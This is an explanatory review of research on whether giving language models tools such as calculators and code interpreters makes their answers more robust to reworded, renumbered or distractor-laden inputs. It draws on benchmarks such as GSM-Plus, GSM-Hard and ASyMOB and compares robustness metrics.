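# Do tools make language models more robust to changes in their input, or do they move the points of failure?

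## What would it mean for tools to make a model more robust?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue text, and people use it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its answer depends partly on how a person words the question. If the person replaces a few words with synonyms or mistypes one, a model that had answered correctly may answer wrongly, even though the correct answer is the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, and they call a model robust when it shows little of it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability to keep producing outputs of similar quality when the input changes slightly.

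Developers can also connect a model to tools, which are outside programs such as calculators, code interpreters, search engines and databases. A calculator returns 391 for 17 × 23 whether the numbers come from a story about ducks or one about train tickets, so a model that uses tools for part of its work ought to give more consistent answers. But the model still has to call the calculator and copy the numbers into it, and both steps depend on how it interprets the question. A tool can also increase the number of correct answers without making answers more consistent, so accuracy and robustness need separate measures.

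### From question to answer through a tool

Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models gives an example in which a user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. The developer's application sends the model the question along with a tool description, which contains a name (get_weather), a short explanation (the tool gets the current weather in a given location) and a schema. The schema specifies that the tool takes one argument, location, which must be text and must be included in every call. A hint beside the argument shows the expected form, "San Francisco, CA".

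The model runs nothing itself. It writes a tool call, a structured message that names get_weather and gives "San Francisco, CA" as the location. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes what happens next: the application runs the operation and sends the result back. (For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do the running.) Suppose the weather service returns fog and 15 °C. The model now has the question, its own call and the result in front of it, and it writes the answer: foggy, 15 degrees. OpenAI's *function calking* guide

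 lists five steps for this round trip. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* lists six, because it counts separately the moment at which the model works out whether it needs a call at all.

A model trained on such a message format has a native interface for tools. Experimenters sometimes use a plain-text loop instead. They prompt the model to write a line beginning with CALL, and a script detects the line, runs the tool and appends a line beginning with REPORT. The steps are the same either way, and a change in the question can affect any of them.

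1. Understanding the question. A typo or an unusual phrase can lead the model to the wrong city or the wrong day.
2. Deciding to call. If the user asks whether San Francisco is foggy, the model may answer from what it learned in training and never check.
3. Choosing the tool. With a forecast tool also on offer, "Will I need a coat?" could lead to either one.
4. Filling in the arguments. A user who writes "SF" may get a call with "SF" in it, which the weather service may not recognise.
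5. Execution. The program runs on whatever arguments it received.
6. Reading the result. The service returns 15, and the model has to report it as Celsius.

Ordinary software executes the tool call, and the model does everything else by predicting text, which is also how it answered questions before it had tools.

### Two hypotheses

Write c(q) for the call that a model makes on question q, and T for the program that answers the call. If T is deterministic, as a calculator is, then for a question q and a reworded version q′:

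if c(q) = c(q′), then T(c(q)) = T(c(q′)).

The hope that tools remove sensitivity rests on the second half of that line. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) builds a system for scientific data analysis on the same idea. In interviews, researchers spell out every decision they apply to their data, such as the fitting model, the spectral window and the quality thresholds, and each tool encodes one such set of decisions. The software rejects a call that violates the schema before anything runs, and a call that conforms runs the same procedure every time, whichever model issued it. This leaves the model few choices, so the wording of the input has few ways to change the result. However, a schema checks only the form of a call, so a well-formed call to the wrong tool still passes.

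The rival hypothesis is that tools move the sensitivity to another place. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, point out that nothing guarantees that a model will make the same tool call under every wording. One of their test items asks for the number of heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) in a molecule. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a tool that counts them and was equally reliable under all five wordings of the question. The model called the tool under four of the wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which shows the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose, ran out of its text budget without making a call, and got the answer wrong. When the experimenters printed the tool's report in the prompt, the model was right under all five.

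Both hypotheses can be true of the same system. A calculator may prevent arithmetic errors on some questions while the model fails to use it on others, and which effect is larger may depend on how the input is changed.

### What can change

A perturbation is a controlled change to the input after which the experimenter still knows the correct answer. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains eight variations of each of 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems. In one original question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which earns her $18. One variation only rephrases the story. Another adds a distractor, in which Janet feeds two eggs to her parrot and a neighbour gives her two to replace them. A third changes the numbers to 20, five, six and $3.

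These changes affect the correct tool call differently. After the rephrasing, the right calculation is still (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, so a robust model should send the calculator the same expression. After the change of numbers, it should send (20 − 5 − 6) × 3 and answer 27. The calculator helps in that case only if the model puts every new number in the right place.

It takes work to check that a change to the input has not altered the correct answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 draft variations, and human annotators then had to revise almost 19% of them. It also matters who could plausibly have made the change. Bogavelli and colleagues separate edits to the user's text, such as changes in spelling and tone, from edits to the prompt template around it, which only a developer controls.

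Distribution shift is a difference between the questions a model trained on and those it is given in use. It can happen without anyone editing a question. For example, a model that learned to call a calculator on school problems may be used on a company's accounts. Distribution shift and perturbation can overlap in practice. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, notes that a model's training data may include GSM8K. If so, changing a problem's numbers also makes a familiar problem unfamiliar, and a lower score could come just as easily from the model no longer being able to recall a memorized answer as from poor reasoning.

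Someone can also change the tool instead of the question, by renaming it, changing its arguments or making it return a wrong value. Robustness to paraphrased questions is not evidence of robustness to any of these changes.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose a model answers N questions, each in an original and a changed version. Let A be the share of originals it answers correctly and A′ the share of changed versions. Both are accuracy levels, and a model can have a high level without being robust. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports almost identical accuracy for GPT-5.2 (99.12%) and Gemini 3 Pro (99.10%) on CruxEval, a test of predicting what short programs do. On perturbed versions, the study's robustness measure shows a change of −19.52 for GPT-5.2 and +0.25 for Gemini 3 Pro.

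The usual measures of loss compare the two levels:

accuracy drop = A − A′

relative drop = (A − A′) / A

Both are net figures, and they hide what happened to individual questions. Kutakh therefore counts a problem as broken if the model solved the original and failed the changed version, and as fixed if it did the reverse. (*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses the word "flip" for a broken problem.) Li and colleagues report the share of pairs that a model solves in both versions. With b broken problems and f fixed ones, the measures fit together:

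accuracy drop = (b − f) / N

share solved in both versions = A − b / N

GPT-4's results on GSM-Plus show how much a net figure can hide. Its accuracy fell from 93.25% to 85.58%, a drop of 7.67 points and a relative drop of 8.2%. It solved both versions in 81.54% of pairs. By subtraction, 11.7% of pairs broke and 4.0% went the other way. Kutakh's own experiment gives a smaller case. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 18 and fixed 5 of 1,000 problems when it reasoned in words, and broke 31 and fixed 14 when it wrote a program. The accuracy drops, 1.3 and 1.7 points, look much alike, yet 23 verdicts changed in one condition and 45 in the other. (A test on the counts of broken, fixed and unchanged problems gave p = 0.096, short of the usual threshold for significance.)

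An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose that on 100 questions, model A falls from 94 correct answers to 86 because nine of its answers change from right to wrong and one changes from wrong to right. Model B falls from 60 to 57, with twelve answers changing from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
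| Accuracy on changed questions | 86% | 57% | A |
| Accuracy drop | 8 points | 3 points | B |
| Relative drop | 8.5% | 5.0% | B |
| Problems broken | 9 | 12 | A |
| Problems fixed | 1 | 9 | see text |
| Pairs solved in both versions | 85% | 48% | A |

B is the more robust model by either drop, yet its verdict changed on 21 questions, compared with ten for A. B's drop looks small because fixed problems offset broken ones, but a model that gets a question right only after a rewording is also sensitive to wording. The totals alone don't show this, since a fall from 60 to 57 could involve anywhere from three broken problems to 43. On the other hand, A's errors more than doubled, from six to 14, which would matter a good deal to someone who relied on it.

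Comparisons of models with and without tools run into this problem. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, added confusingly similar people or things to arithmetic problems. The accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 91.0% to 81.4% when it reasoned in words, and from 51.2% to 48.0% when it had a calculator. Judged by accuracy drop, the calculator made the model three times as robust, even though the model with the calculator was wrong about half the time.

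Wording spread belongs to a pair of models. For each wording w, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski take the difference D(w) between the accuracies of two models, and then its range:

wording spread = largest D(w) − smallest D(w)

In the invented example, A leads B by 34 points under one wording and by 29 under the other, so the spread is five points. If B had lost eight points, as A did, the spread would be zero even though both models got worse. A small spread therefore means that a ranking holds up when the wording changes, but it doesn't show whether either model is robust.

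All of these measures need a baseline, because some models give different answers to an identical prompt. Bogavelli and colleagues run every prompt twice, unchanged, to measure this variation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated one batch of questions about financial tables, 49% of the predictions changed, although the spread across wordings moved by no more than 3.6 points in any batch they repeated.

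### How sensitive are models without tools?

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the colon after "Answer". In its best-known result, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on one task differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was much smaller, at 7.5 points. The models date from 2023, and the scoring method has since been questioned.

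Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by which of the permitted answers it gave the highest probability, rather than by the text it would write. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models under twelve prompt templates and compared such mechanical scoring with a second language model that judged whether each written answer was correct. For Gemma-2, a small Google model, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates on a set of school science questions fell from 28 points to half a point when the judge did the scoring. On mathematics problems, a script that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity came from marking correct answers wrong.

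This holds for average accuracy, but less well for single questions. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each of six benchmarks. The verdict was the same under all twelve templates for 73% of the questions, and for 52% on the hardest science set. They take this as evidence of stability, but it also means that more than a quarter of the questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Average accuracy can stay the same when a new template makes some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right. Scoring is a further problem in tool experiments. A model with tools usually writes its answer in a different format, so a careless scoring script could by itself create or hide a difference in robustness.

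Rewording the question has a clearer effect. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell by 7.72 points on average when synonyms replaced words and by 1.64 when only the sentence structure changed. The synonym figure probably overstates the effect of changes that preserve meaning. In the study's own example, the answer "Hierarchy of needs" becomes "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a psychology student who had learned Maslow's term hesitate. On a reading test where the rewriting had to leave the answer phrase in the passage unchanged, the drops were much closer, at 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for sentence structure on a measure of word overlap.

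Kostić and colleagues also find that larger models lose more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and accuracy drop. This is partly because the drop is measured in percentage points. Two of the smallest models score 25.7% and 13.3% on the original questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so they have little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-3B drops 7.0 points from 58.0%, and Llama-3.3-70B drops 9.3 points from 80.4%. As a share of its original accuracy, the smaller model loses slightly more, 12.1% compared with 11.6%.

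Stronger models still have this problem. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two flagship models of 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest loss within each type of change. With typos and other damage to words, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and GPT-5 lost 9.3. With paraphrases, Claude lost 0.4 points and GPT-5 lost 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Each model ran only once, so the numbers include some run-to-run variation. Across all the models in the study, a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

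## Does running code protect answers when numbers and names change?

In experiments, running code has protected answers well when the numbers become large or the calculation becomes long, but little or not at all when the model can already do the arithmetic itself. A change of numbers ought to be the easiest change for a model with a code interpreter to handle, because the new question needs the same operations as the old one and a computer multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. A change of names should matter even less, since names don't affect the calculation.

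### From story to program

On the GSM-Plus question about Janet's ducks, a model that reasons in words writes out a chain of thought: Janet sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, so she earns 9 × 2 = $18. It produces each of those results by predicting text. In program-aided solving, the model writes a short program instead:

```
eggs_laid = 16
eggs_eaten = 3
eggs_baked = 4
price = 2
eggs_sold = eggs_laid - eggs_eaten - eggs_baked
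answer = eggs_sold * price
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 18. If the numbers change, the model has to rewrite only the first four lines. In one variation, the ducks lay 1,600 eggs and Janet bakes with 400. The last two lines stay the same, and the answer is $2,394.

The interpreter cannot check whether those two lines fit the story. If the model left out the eggs that Janet uses for baking, the program would return 26 without an error message. Li and colleagues give two models' answers to another question, in which Betsy and Donovan cook a meal in 9.8 hours and Betsy's part takes 1.8 times as long as Donovan's. Abel-13B, which reasons in words, set up the right equation and found that Donovan needed 3.5 hours, but then worked out 1.8 × 3.5 as 6 instead of 6.3. SEGO-13B, which writes programs, gave Donovan 4.5 hours, which does not follow from the question, and multiplied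 it by 1.8. An interpreter would have corrected Abel's multiplication, but it could not correct SEGO's mistake, which was in the 4.5 and not in the multiplication. Both models had solved the original version, in which Betsy's part took 18 minutes longer than Donovan's and the whole meal took 98 minutes.

### Large numbers

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-aided language models, and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022) proposed a very similar method shortly afterwards. Gao and colleagues prompted Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, with a few worked examples whose solutions were programs. A script then ran the program Codex wrote for the new question. This setup fixed both whether to use a tool and which one to use, so Codex could not fail at either choice.

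Gao and colleagues also built GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so a good score on it is poor evidence that a model can calculate with larger numbers.

| Method (Codex) | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Accuracy drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | 5.0% | 14.7 points | 75% |
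| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% | 42.5 points | 65% |
| Program and interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% | 10.8 points | 15% |

(The drops here follow from the accuracies in the results table. The running text of *PAL* has slightly different figures, a loss of almost 70% for chain of thought and 14.3% for programs, and Kutakh quotes those.)

Large numbers could hurt chain of thought by causing arithmetic errors or by leading the model to choose the wrong operations. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of solutions and found that in 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical before and after the numbers were made larger. One question was about the price of a $140 bag after a 5% discount. Codex took 95% of the price and answered $133. When the price was raised to about $3.92 million, it again took 95%, but its answer was about $5,000 too high.

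A further experiment separates writing code from running it. When Codex had to write the program and then state the output itself, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, not far above the 19.7% it reached with no reasoning, so nearly all the benefit came from the interpreter. Using examples with big numbers instead of an interpreter raised chain-of-thought accuracy on GSM-Hard only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

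The GSM-Hard answer key could contain PAL's own mistakes. Recalculating 1,319 answers by hand would have taken too long, so Gao and colleagues took the programs PAL had written that answered the original questions correctly, put in the larger number and ran them again. They worked out only 50 answers by hand. If a program had reached the right original answer by a faulty route, its mistake would be in the key, and PAL could score a point by repeating it. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs and found no such case. Some of the new questions also make no sense. One asks how many cars at a bumper car rink are yellow if there are 75 in total and 9,318,738 are red. The formula gives about minus 46.6 million, and a model that pointed out the contradiction would presumably have lost the point. Still, these flaws are unlikely to explain the 38-point gap between the two methods, given how often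 the reasoning was the same and only the arithmetic failed.

The protection also depends on how well the model writes code. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, programs solved 8.6% of GSM8K and chain of thought 26.5%. With its successor, text-davinci-002, programs solved 65.8% and chain of thought 46.9%. Variable names can also affect whether the model writes a correct program, even though an interpreter treats "bagels" and "b" the same. When Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive variable names in their worked examples with single letters, accuracy on mathematical problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%.

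### Other changes to the same problems

GSM-Hard changes only the size of one number, which is the change an interpreter is best suited to handle. GSM-Plus tests more kinds of changes. Among its models with 13 billion parameters, the program-writing MAmmoTH-Coder lost 11.8% of its accuracy when the numbers changed, while Abel, which reasons in words, lost 14.0%. Distractors reduced accuracy more for two program-writing models, MAmmoTH (40.6%) and SEGO (43.9%), than for two that reason in words, Abel (31.8%) and MetaMath (39.4%).

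Li and colleagues describe one such failure. Jack has $100, Sophia gives him a fifth of her $100, and the task is to find how much Jack has now. The variation adds that Sophia spends $30 of her remaining money on a book, which leaves the answer at $120. MAmmoTH-13B wrote a program with a variable for each number in the text, subtracted 0.2 and then 30 from 100, and returned 69.8.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about code than they appear, because the models differ in more than their output format. MAmmoTH-Coder builds on CodeLlama, which had extra training on code, and was trained on about 260,000 mathematical examples. Abel builds on LLaMA-2 and was trained on data that its developers have not released. With distractors, the two models that reason in words differ by 7.6 points, while MetaMath and MAmmoTH, which use different formats, differ by 1.2. Over all eight kinds of variation,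 MAmmoTH-Coder-13B loses 32.3% and Abel-13B loses 32.0%. Differences in training could easily account for gaps of this size.

Models that write programs also fail on some numerical changes. In one question, Paul has 80 marbles and loses 1/4 of them. SEGO-13B wrote a correct line of code that subtracts a quarter of the marbles. When the question gave the same fraction as 0.25, the model subtracted 0.25 of a marble, which left Paul with 79.75. The model made this mistake when it wrote the code, before the interpreter ran it.

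Li and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison of four prompting methods within the same model. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B on 120 original questions and their 960 variations. Asking for a program was the least effective method on every kind of variation. For MAmmoTH-70B, which had special training in mathematics, the four methods worked about equally well. These results are about accuracy, not how much accuracy drops when questions change, but they go against the idea that programs are the safer choice whenever a question changes.

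### When the model can already do the arithmetic

Kutakh measured the loss in performance directly, using one model throughout. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a dataset that Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues made from GSM8K by changing names and numbers while keeping each problem's structure. According to Kutakh, they found that such changes could lower a model's performance by up to 15%. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, worked on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems using chain of thought, PAL and step-by-step coding. In step-by-step coding, the model writes code for one step, receives the output and then writes the next step, for up to 15 rounds. All three prompts included the same eight worked examples.

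| Method | Original | Changed | Accuracy drop | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 points | 18 | 5 |
| PAL | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 points | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 points | 25 | 11 |

Kutakh expected PAL to be the most robust method, partly because of GSM-Hard, but it was the least robust. This was probably a ceiling effect. With chain of thought, Haiku missed only 21 of the 1,000 original problems, so even if every miss had been an arithmetic error, a perfect calculator could have added at most 2.1 points. Codex in 2022 made far more arithmetic errors that an interpreter could remove. Kutakh argues that once a model can do school arithmetic, the remaining risk is a wrong formula. The interpreter runs a wrong formula as written, whereas a model that reasons in words may still correct itself along the way. Working step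 by step doesn't solve this, since later steps build on the same misreading.

The prompts may also have put code at a disadvantage. In the PAL condition, Kutakh's script supplied the first line of a Python function and Haiku had to continue it, so it could not reason through the problem in words first. A model that can reason before calling an interpreter might do better. Chain of thought may also have benefited from memorisation, as Kutakh acknowledges, because GSM-Symbolic was public before Haiku's training data ended. A memorised answer is more useful to a model that writes an answer than to one that must write a working program.

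The differences between the methods could be due to chance (p = 0.096). That p-value is only approximate, because the chi-squared test assumes that each method was tested on a separate set of problems, but all three were tested on the same ones. A test that compared the methods problem by problem would suit the design better.

The pairs are not independent either, and this probably matters more. The sample contains several variants of the same original, and one question, about the corn and cannoli at Allan's house, accounts for 11 pairs. All three methods solved its original almost every time. On the changed versions, the two code methods failed nine times out of 11 and chain of thought failed twice. Without this question, the counts of broken problems would be roughly 22 for PAL, 16 for step-by-step code and 16 for chain of thought. Much of code's apparent disadvantage thus comes from one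 question, and its wording is ambiguous. Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could refer to the cannoli he bought or to those he now has.

The fixed problems cluster in the same way. Five of the 11 for step-by-step coding come from another question, which asks how long a man spends each week writing to his pen pals. Step-by-step coding answered six hours instead of three all eight times it was given the original, but was wrong on only three of the eight changed versions.

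The answer key to one problem may be wrong. Pat wants to fill a flower bed 111 feet long with flowers that are 12 inches wide, leaving 1.5 feet between plants. She already has 17 flowers, and each additional one costs $6. All three methods gave about $162 every time, but the key gives $342. Kutakh treats this as a failure of understanding, while allowing that the question may be ambiguous. If the gaps lie only between plants, both answers are wrong. Exactly 45 flowers fit, with 45 feet of flowers and 66 feet of gaps, so Pat needs 28 more, which cost $168. Dividing 111 by 2.5 and rounding down gives 44 flowers and a cost of $162, because it counts a gap for every flower, including the last. The key's answer assumes that each flower takes up 1.5 feet in total, and it is much further from $168 than the model's.

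The experiment makes it unlikely that running code greatly protects Haiku's answers on problems at this level. But it produced too few failures, several of them from the same questions, to show that code makes Haiku less robust.

### Algebra and calculus

University mathematics leaves strong models more room for error. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, began with 100 problems on integrals, limits, series, differential equations and hypergeometric functions, and built a test set of 35,368 problems from them. The problems contain formulas and no stories, so a model does not have to translate a text into mathematics. The changes are of four kinds:

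- Symbolic changes add letters. The integral of x²eˣ, for example, could become the integral of x²e^(Fx), which calls for the same technique.
- Numeric changes put whole numbers of up to ten digits in place of the added letters, mostly one number at a time.
- The "variance" set replaces all the added letters with random two- or three-digit numbers, in 50 versions for each length.
- Equivalence changes insert expressions that equal 1, such as sin²x + cos²x, so that the answer stays the same.

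Five of the models could run code. Shalyt and colleagues told each of them either to use Python or to assume it had no computer, and a script checked the answers by algebra and by substituting numbers. They conclude that code tools "stabilize performance, particularly for weaker models". We can check this by dividing a model's accuracy on the whole set by its accuracy on the originals, which gives the share of accuracy it keeps.

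| Model | Originals: without / with code | Whole set: without / with code | Share kept: without / with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% / 76% | 16.8% / 35.3% | 42% / 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% / 83% | 48.9% / 46.2% | 62% / 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% / 91% | 54.9% / 58.1% | 63% / 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% / 87% | 78.5% / 69.5% | 83% / 80% |
| o4-mini | 95% / 92% | 78.1% / 76.1% | 82% / 83% |

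Code roughly doubled GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals and on the whole set, so the share of accuracy it kept from one to the other hardly changed. Code did not help o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two strongest models in the table, and it lowered Gemini's accuracy on the whole set by nine points. No model's share rose by more than about four points. Measured by the drop in accuracy, GPT-4o even looks less robust with code, since its accuracy fell by 40.7 points with code and 23.2 without.

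The averages conceal one real case of protection, which appears in GPT-4o's results for each kind of change.

| Change | Problems | GPT-4o keeps, without code | GPT-4o keeps, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 1,348 | 86% | 75% |
| Numeric | 4,590 | 81% | 81% |
| Variance set | 10,000 | 54% | 78% |
| Equivalence | 19,330 | 23% | 20% |

Code made a large difference when random numbers replaced all the letters. It made none on the numeric set, and the share of accuracy kept was lower with code on symbolic and equivalence changes. Some of these gaps may be noise, because each share depends on accuracy over only 100 originals, which has a standard error of four to five points. That could explain a difference such as 46% against 42%, and perhaps even 75% against 86%, but the gap on the variance set is probably too wide to be noise. Equivalence problems make up more than half of the full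 set, so any average over it mostly reflects them.

The equivalence results show a limit in the tool itself. Without a language model, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, solved all the original problems, though Shalyt and colleagues had used such software to validate them, which favours SymPy. It solved 65.2% of the numeric problems, 56.7% of the symbolic ones and only 21.9% of those with inserted expressions. SymPy does not recognise two of the five harder inserted expressions as equal to 1. It may solve one formula and fail on another that has the same value but is written differently, so using a tool does not necessarily remove sensitivity to the form of the input. WolframAlpha, an online calculator for mathematics, returned a wrong limit for one of the symbolic variants.

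A model can sometimes get around this by preparing the problem before it calls the tool. GPT-4o and standard algebra software each failed to solve the same integral on their own. When the prompt told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution and then write code for the software, the combination solved it. This is a single chosen example, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it does. Shalyt and colleagues suspect that the strongest models gained nothing from code because most of the problems they still fail are ones that a simple call to SymPy cannot solve either.

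### Longer problems

A question can also get longer while its rules stay the same. Gao and colleagues tested this with questions about rows of coloured objects on a table. As the number of objects grew, chain of thought's accuracy became unstable and fell, while PAL's stayed close to 100%. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* offers an explanation. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time and a problem needs 50 of them, the chance that all are right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In a program, a loop that does 50 additions is no longer than one that does five.

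The 2025 dispute over growing puzzles began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four kinds of puzzle and deliberately gave them no tools. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every puzzle with five disks (31 moves), but models began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves). Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero or close to it for every model in the study.

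Critics replied that long answers alone could produce such a collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it will finish five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks about three times in 100,000. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the mistakes do not follow this pattern. Claude made its first wrong move before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after more than 100 moves with ten. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both. Shojaee and colleagues also removed random sampling from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, and it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. Near the point of collapse, models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines two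 of the puzzles, mentions the possibility that the models had somehow registered that they could not finish.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, but it still failed at about the same puzzle size. The difficulty therefore lay at least partly in execution, which an interpreter takes over. To move n disks, a program moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others onto it. A few lines of Python do this for any n, so going from five disks to ten only requires changing one number.

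Shojaee and colleagues say they did not allow this because they wanted to measure reasoning, and a model has probably seen the well-known programs for these puzzles in training. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. They also doubt that a model that cannot follow steps reliably could write complex code. Their first argument is a good reason to leave tools out of a test of reasoning. But someone who needs the list of moves has no reason to care where the program came from, and a model with an interpreter is more likely to solve the Tower of Hanoi because the program is familiar.

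Their doubt about code is more convincing for River Crossing, another of the puzzles. Three actors and their three agents must cross a river in a boat for two, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The solution takes only 11 moves, so its length can't explain why Claude could produce only about four valid ones. A program could search every arrangement of six people and a boat on two banks, of which there are at most 128, but a model that misunderstood the rule about agents would write the same mistake into the code.

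*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) directly tested tool use on problems of increasing size, although the tool was not a code interpreter. The study trained models such as Mamba, which compresses what it reads into a fixed-size memory and so tends to lose details of long inputs. In one task, the model received a graph written as Python code, along with values for the input variables, and could call a search tool that listed every occurrence of a given pattern. After training on smaller graphs, the models solved graphs with 1,000 nodes. Because they had been trained to use this tool on this kind of task, the result is weak evidence about how a general-purpose model would use a tool.

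Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, turn the intuition about length into a formal argument. Let q(y|x) be the probability that a model without tools writes the solution y to the problem x, and let p(y|x) be the probability for the same model with an interpreter. They count a solution as within a model's reach if its probability is at least some small number ε, and they prove that for some problems the model with the interpreter can reach strictly more solutions. One half of the proof is short: the model with the interpreter can ignore it and write whatever it would have written anyway. For the other half, they take a problem that requires the output of a function whose results look random, as those of a cryptographic hash function do. If the output is m bits long, a model without the tool can only guess it, so for a solution y* that contains it,

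q(y*|x) = p(y*|x) × 2⁻ᵐ

With a large enough m, the left side falls below ε while p(y*|x) stays above it.

Their second theorem deals with problems that a model could in principle work through in words. Checking n numbers one by one takes more text as n grows, whereas a loop takes the same few dozen tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) whether n is ten or ten million. So for any limit on the length of the text, only the model with the interpreter can finish problems above a certain size. This is the best theoretical reason to expect code to protect answers as problems grow, but it holds only if the result is short, because Lin and Xu also count the tool's output towards the limit. A program that returned the full solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi would add more than a million moves to the text.

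Both theorems are about which solutions a model can produce, not how often it will produce them. A real model may use the interpreter badly on a problem that it could have solved in words, and Lin and Xu's experiment contains such cases. They compared Qwen3-8B trained with an interpreter to Qwen3-8B without tools on 512 hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each. On 15.4% of the problems only the version with the interpreter succeeded, and on 1.8% only the version without it did. The extra training may account for part of the gain. A single success in 256 attempts also counts as solving a problem, so a model could go from 200 successes to two after a change of numbers and keep the same score.

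## Do tools help when a question contains misleading text?

Tools give a model little protection from misleading text, because the model has to decide which parts of the question matter before it can write a tool call. In the experiment that tests this most closely, models with a calculator solved fewer arithmetic problems than the same models without one, whether or not the problems contained distractors. Distractors usually reduced accuracy less for the models with a calculator. On factual questions, however, they usually reduced accuracy more for the models with tools.

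### Irrelevant sentences and programs

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence, in many versions, to 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so she spends $48 on soap in a year. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. Codex wrote a program that multiplied 2 by 12 when it should have divided 12 by 2, and the interpreter returned $192. When Codex reasoned in words, it answered $96. Neither answer uses the 10 from the added sentence, so a distractor can disrupt the reasoning without supplying a wrong number.

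On 4,000 such problems, accuracy fell by 22.6 points with chain of thought, from 95.0% to 72.4%, and by 28.6 points with programs, from 83.0% to 54.4%. Unlike the GSM-Plus comparison between separately trained models, this one used the same model for both methods, so differences in training can't explain the result. The size of the irrelevant number hardly affected the programs' accuracy, which was 54.3% when the number was close to the problem's own numbers and 54.5% when it was not. The topic of the sentence had a larger effect, with accuracy at 44.1% when it fitted the story and 63.5% when it did not. We would expect this pattern if the interpreter calculated correctly and the mistakes were in the programs Codex wrote.

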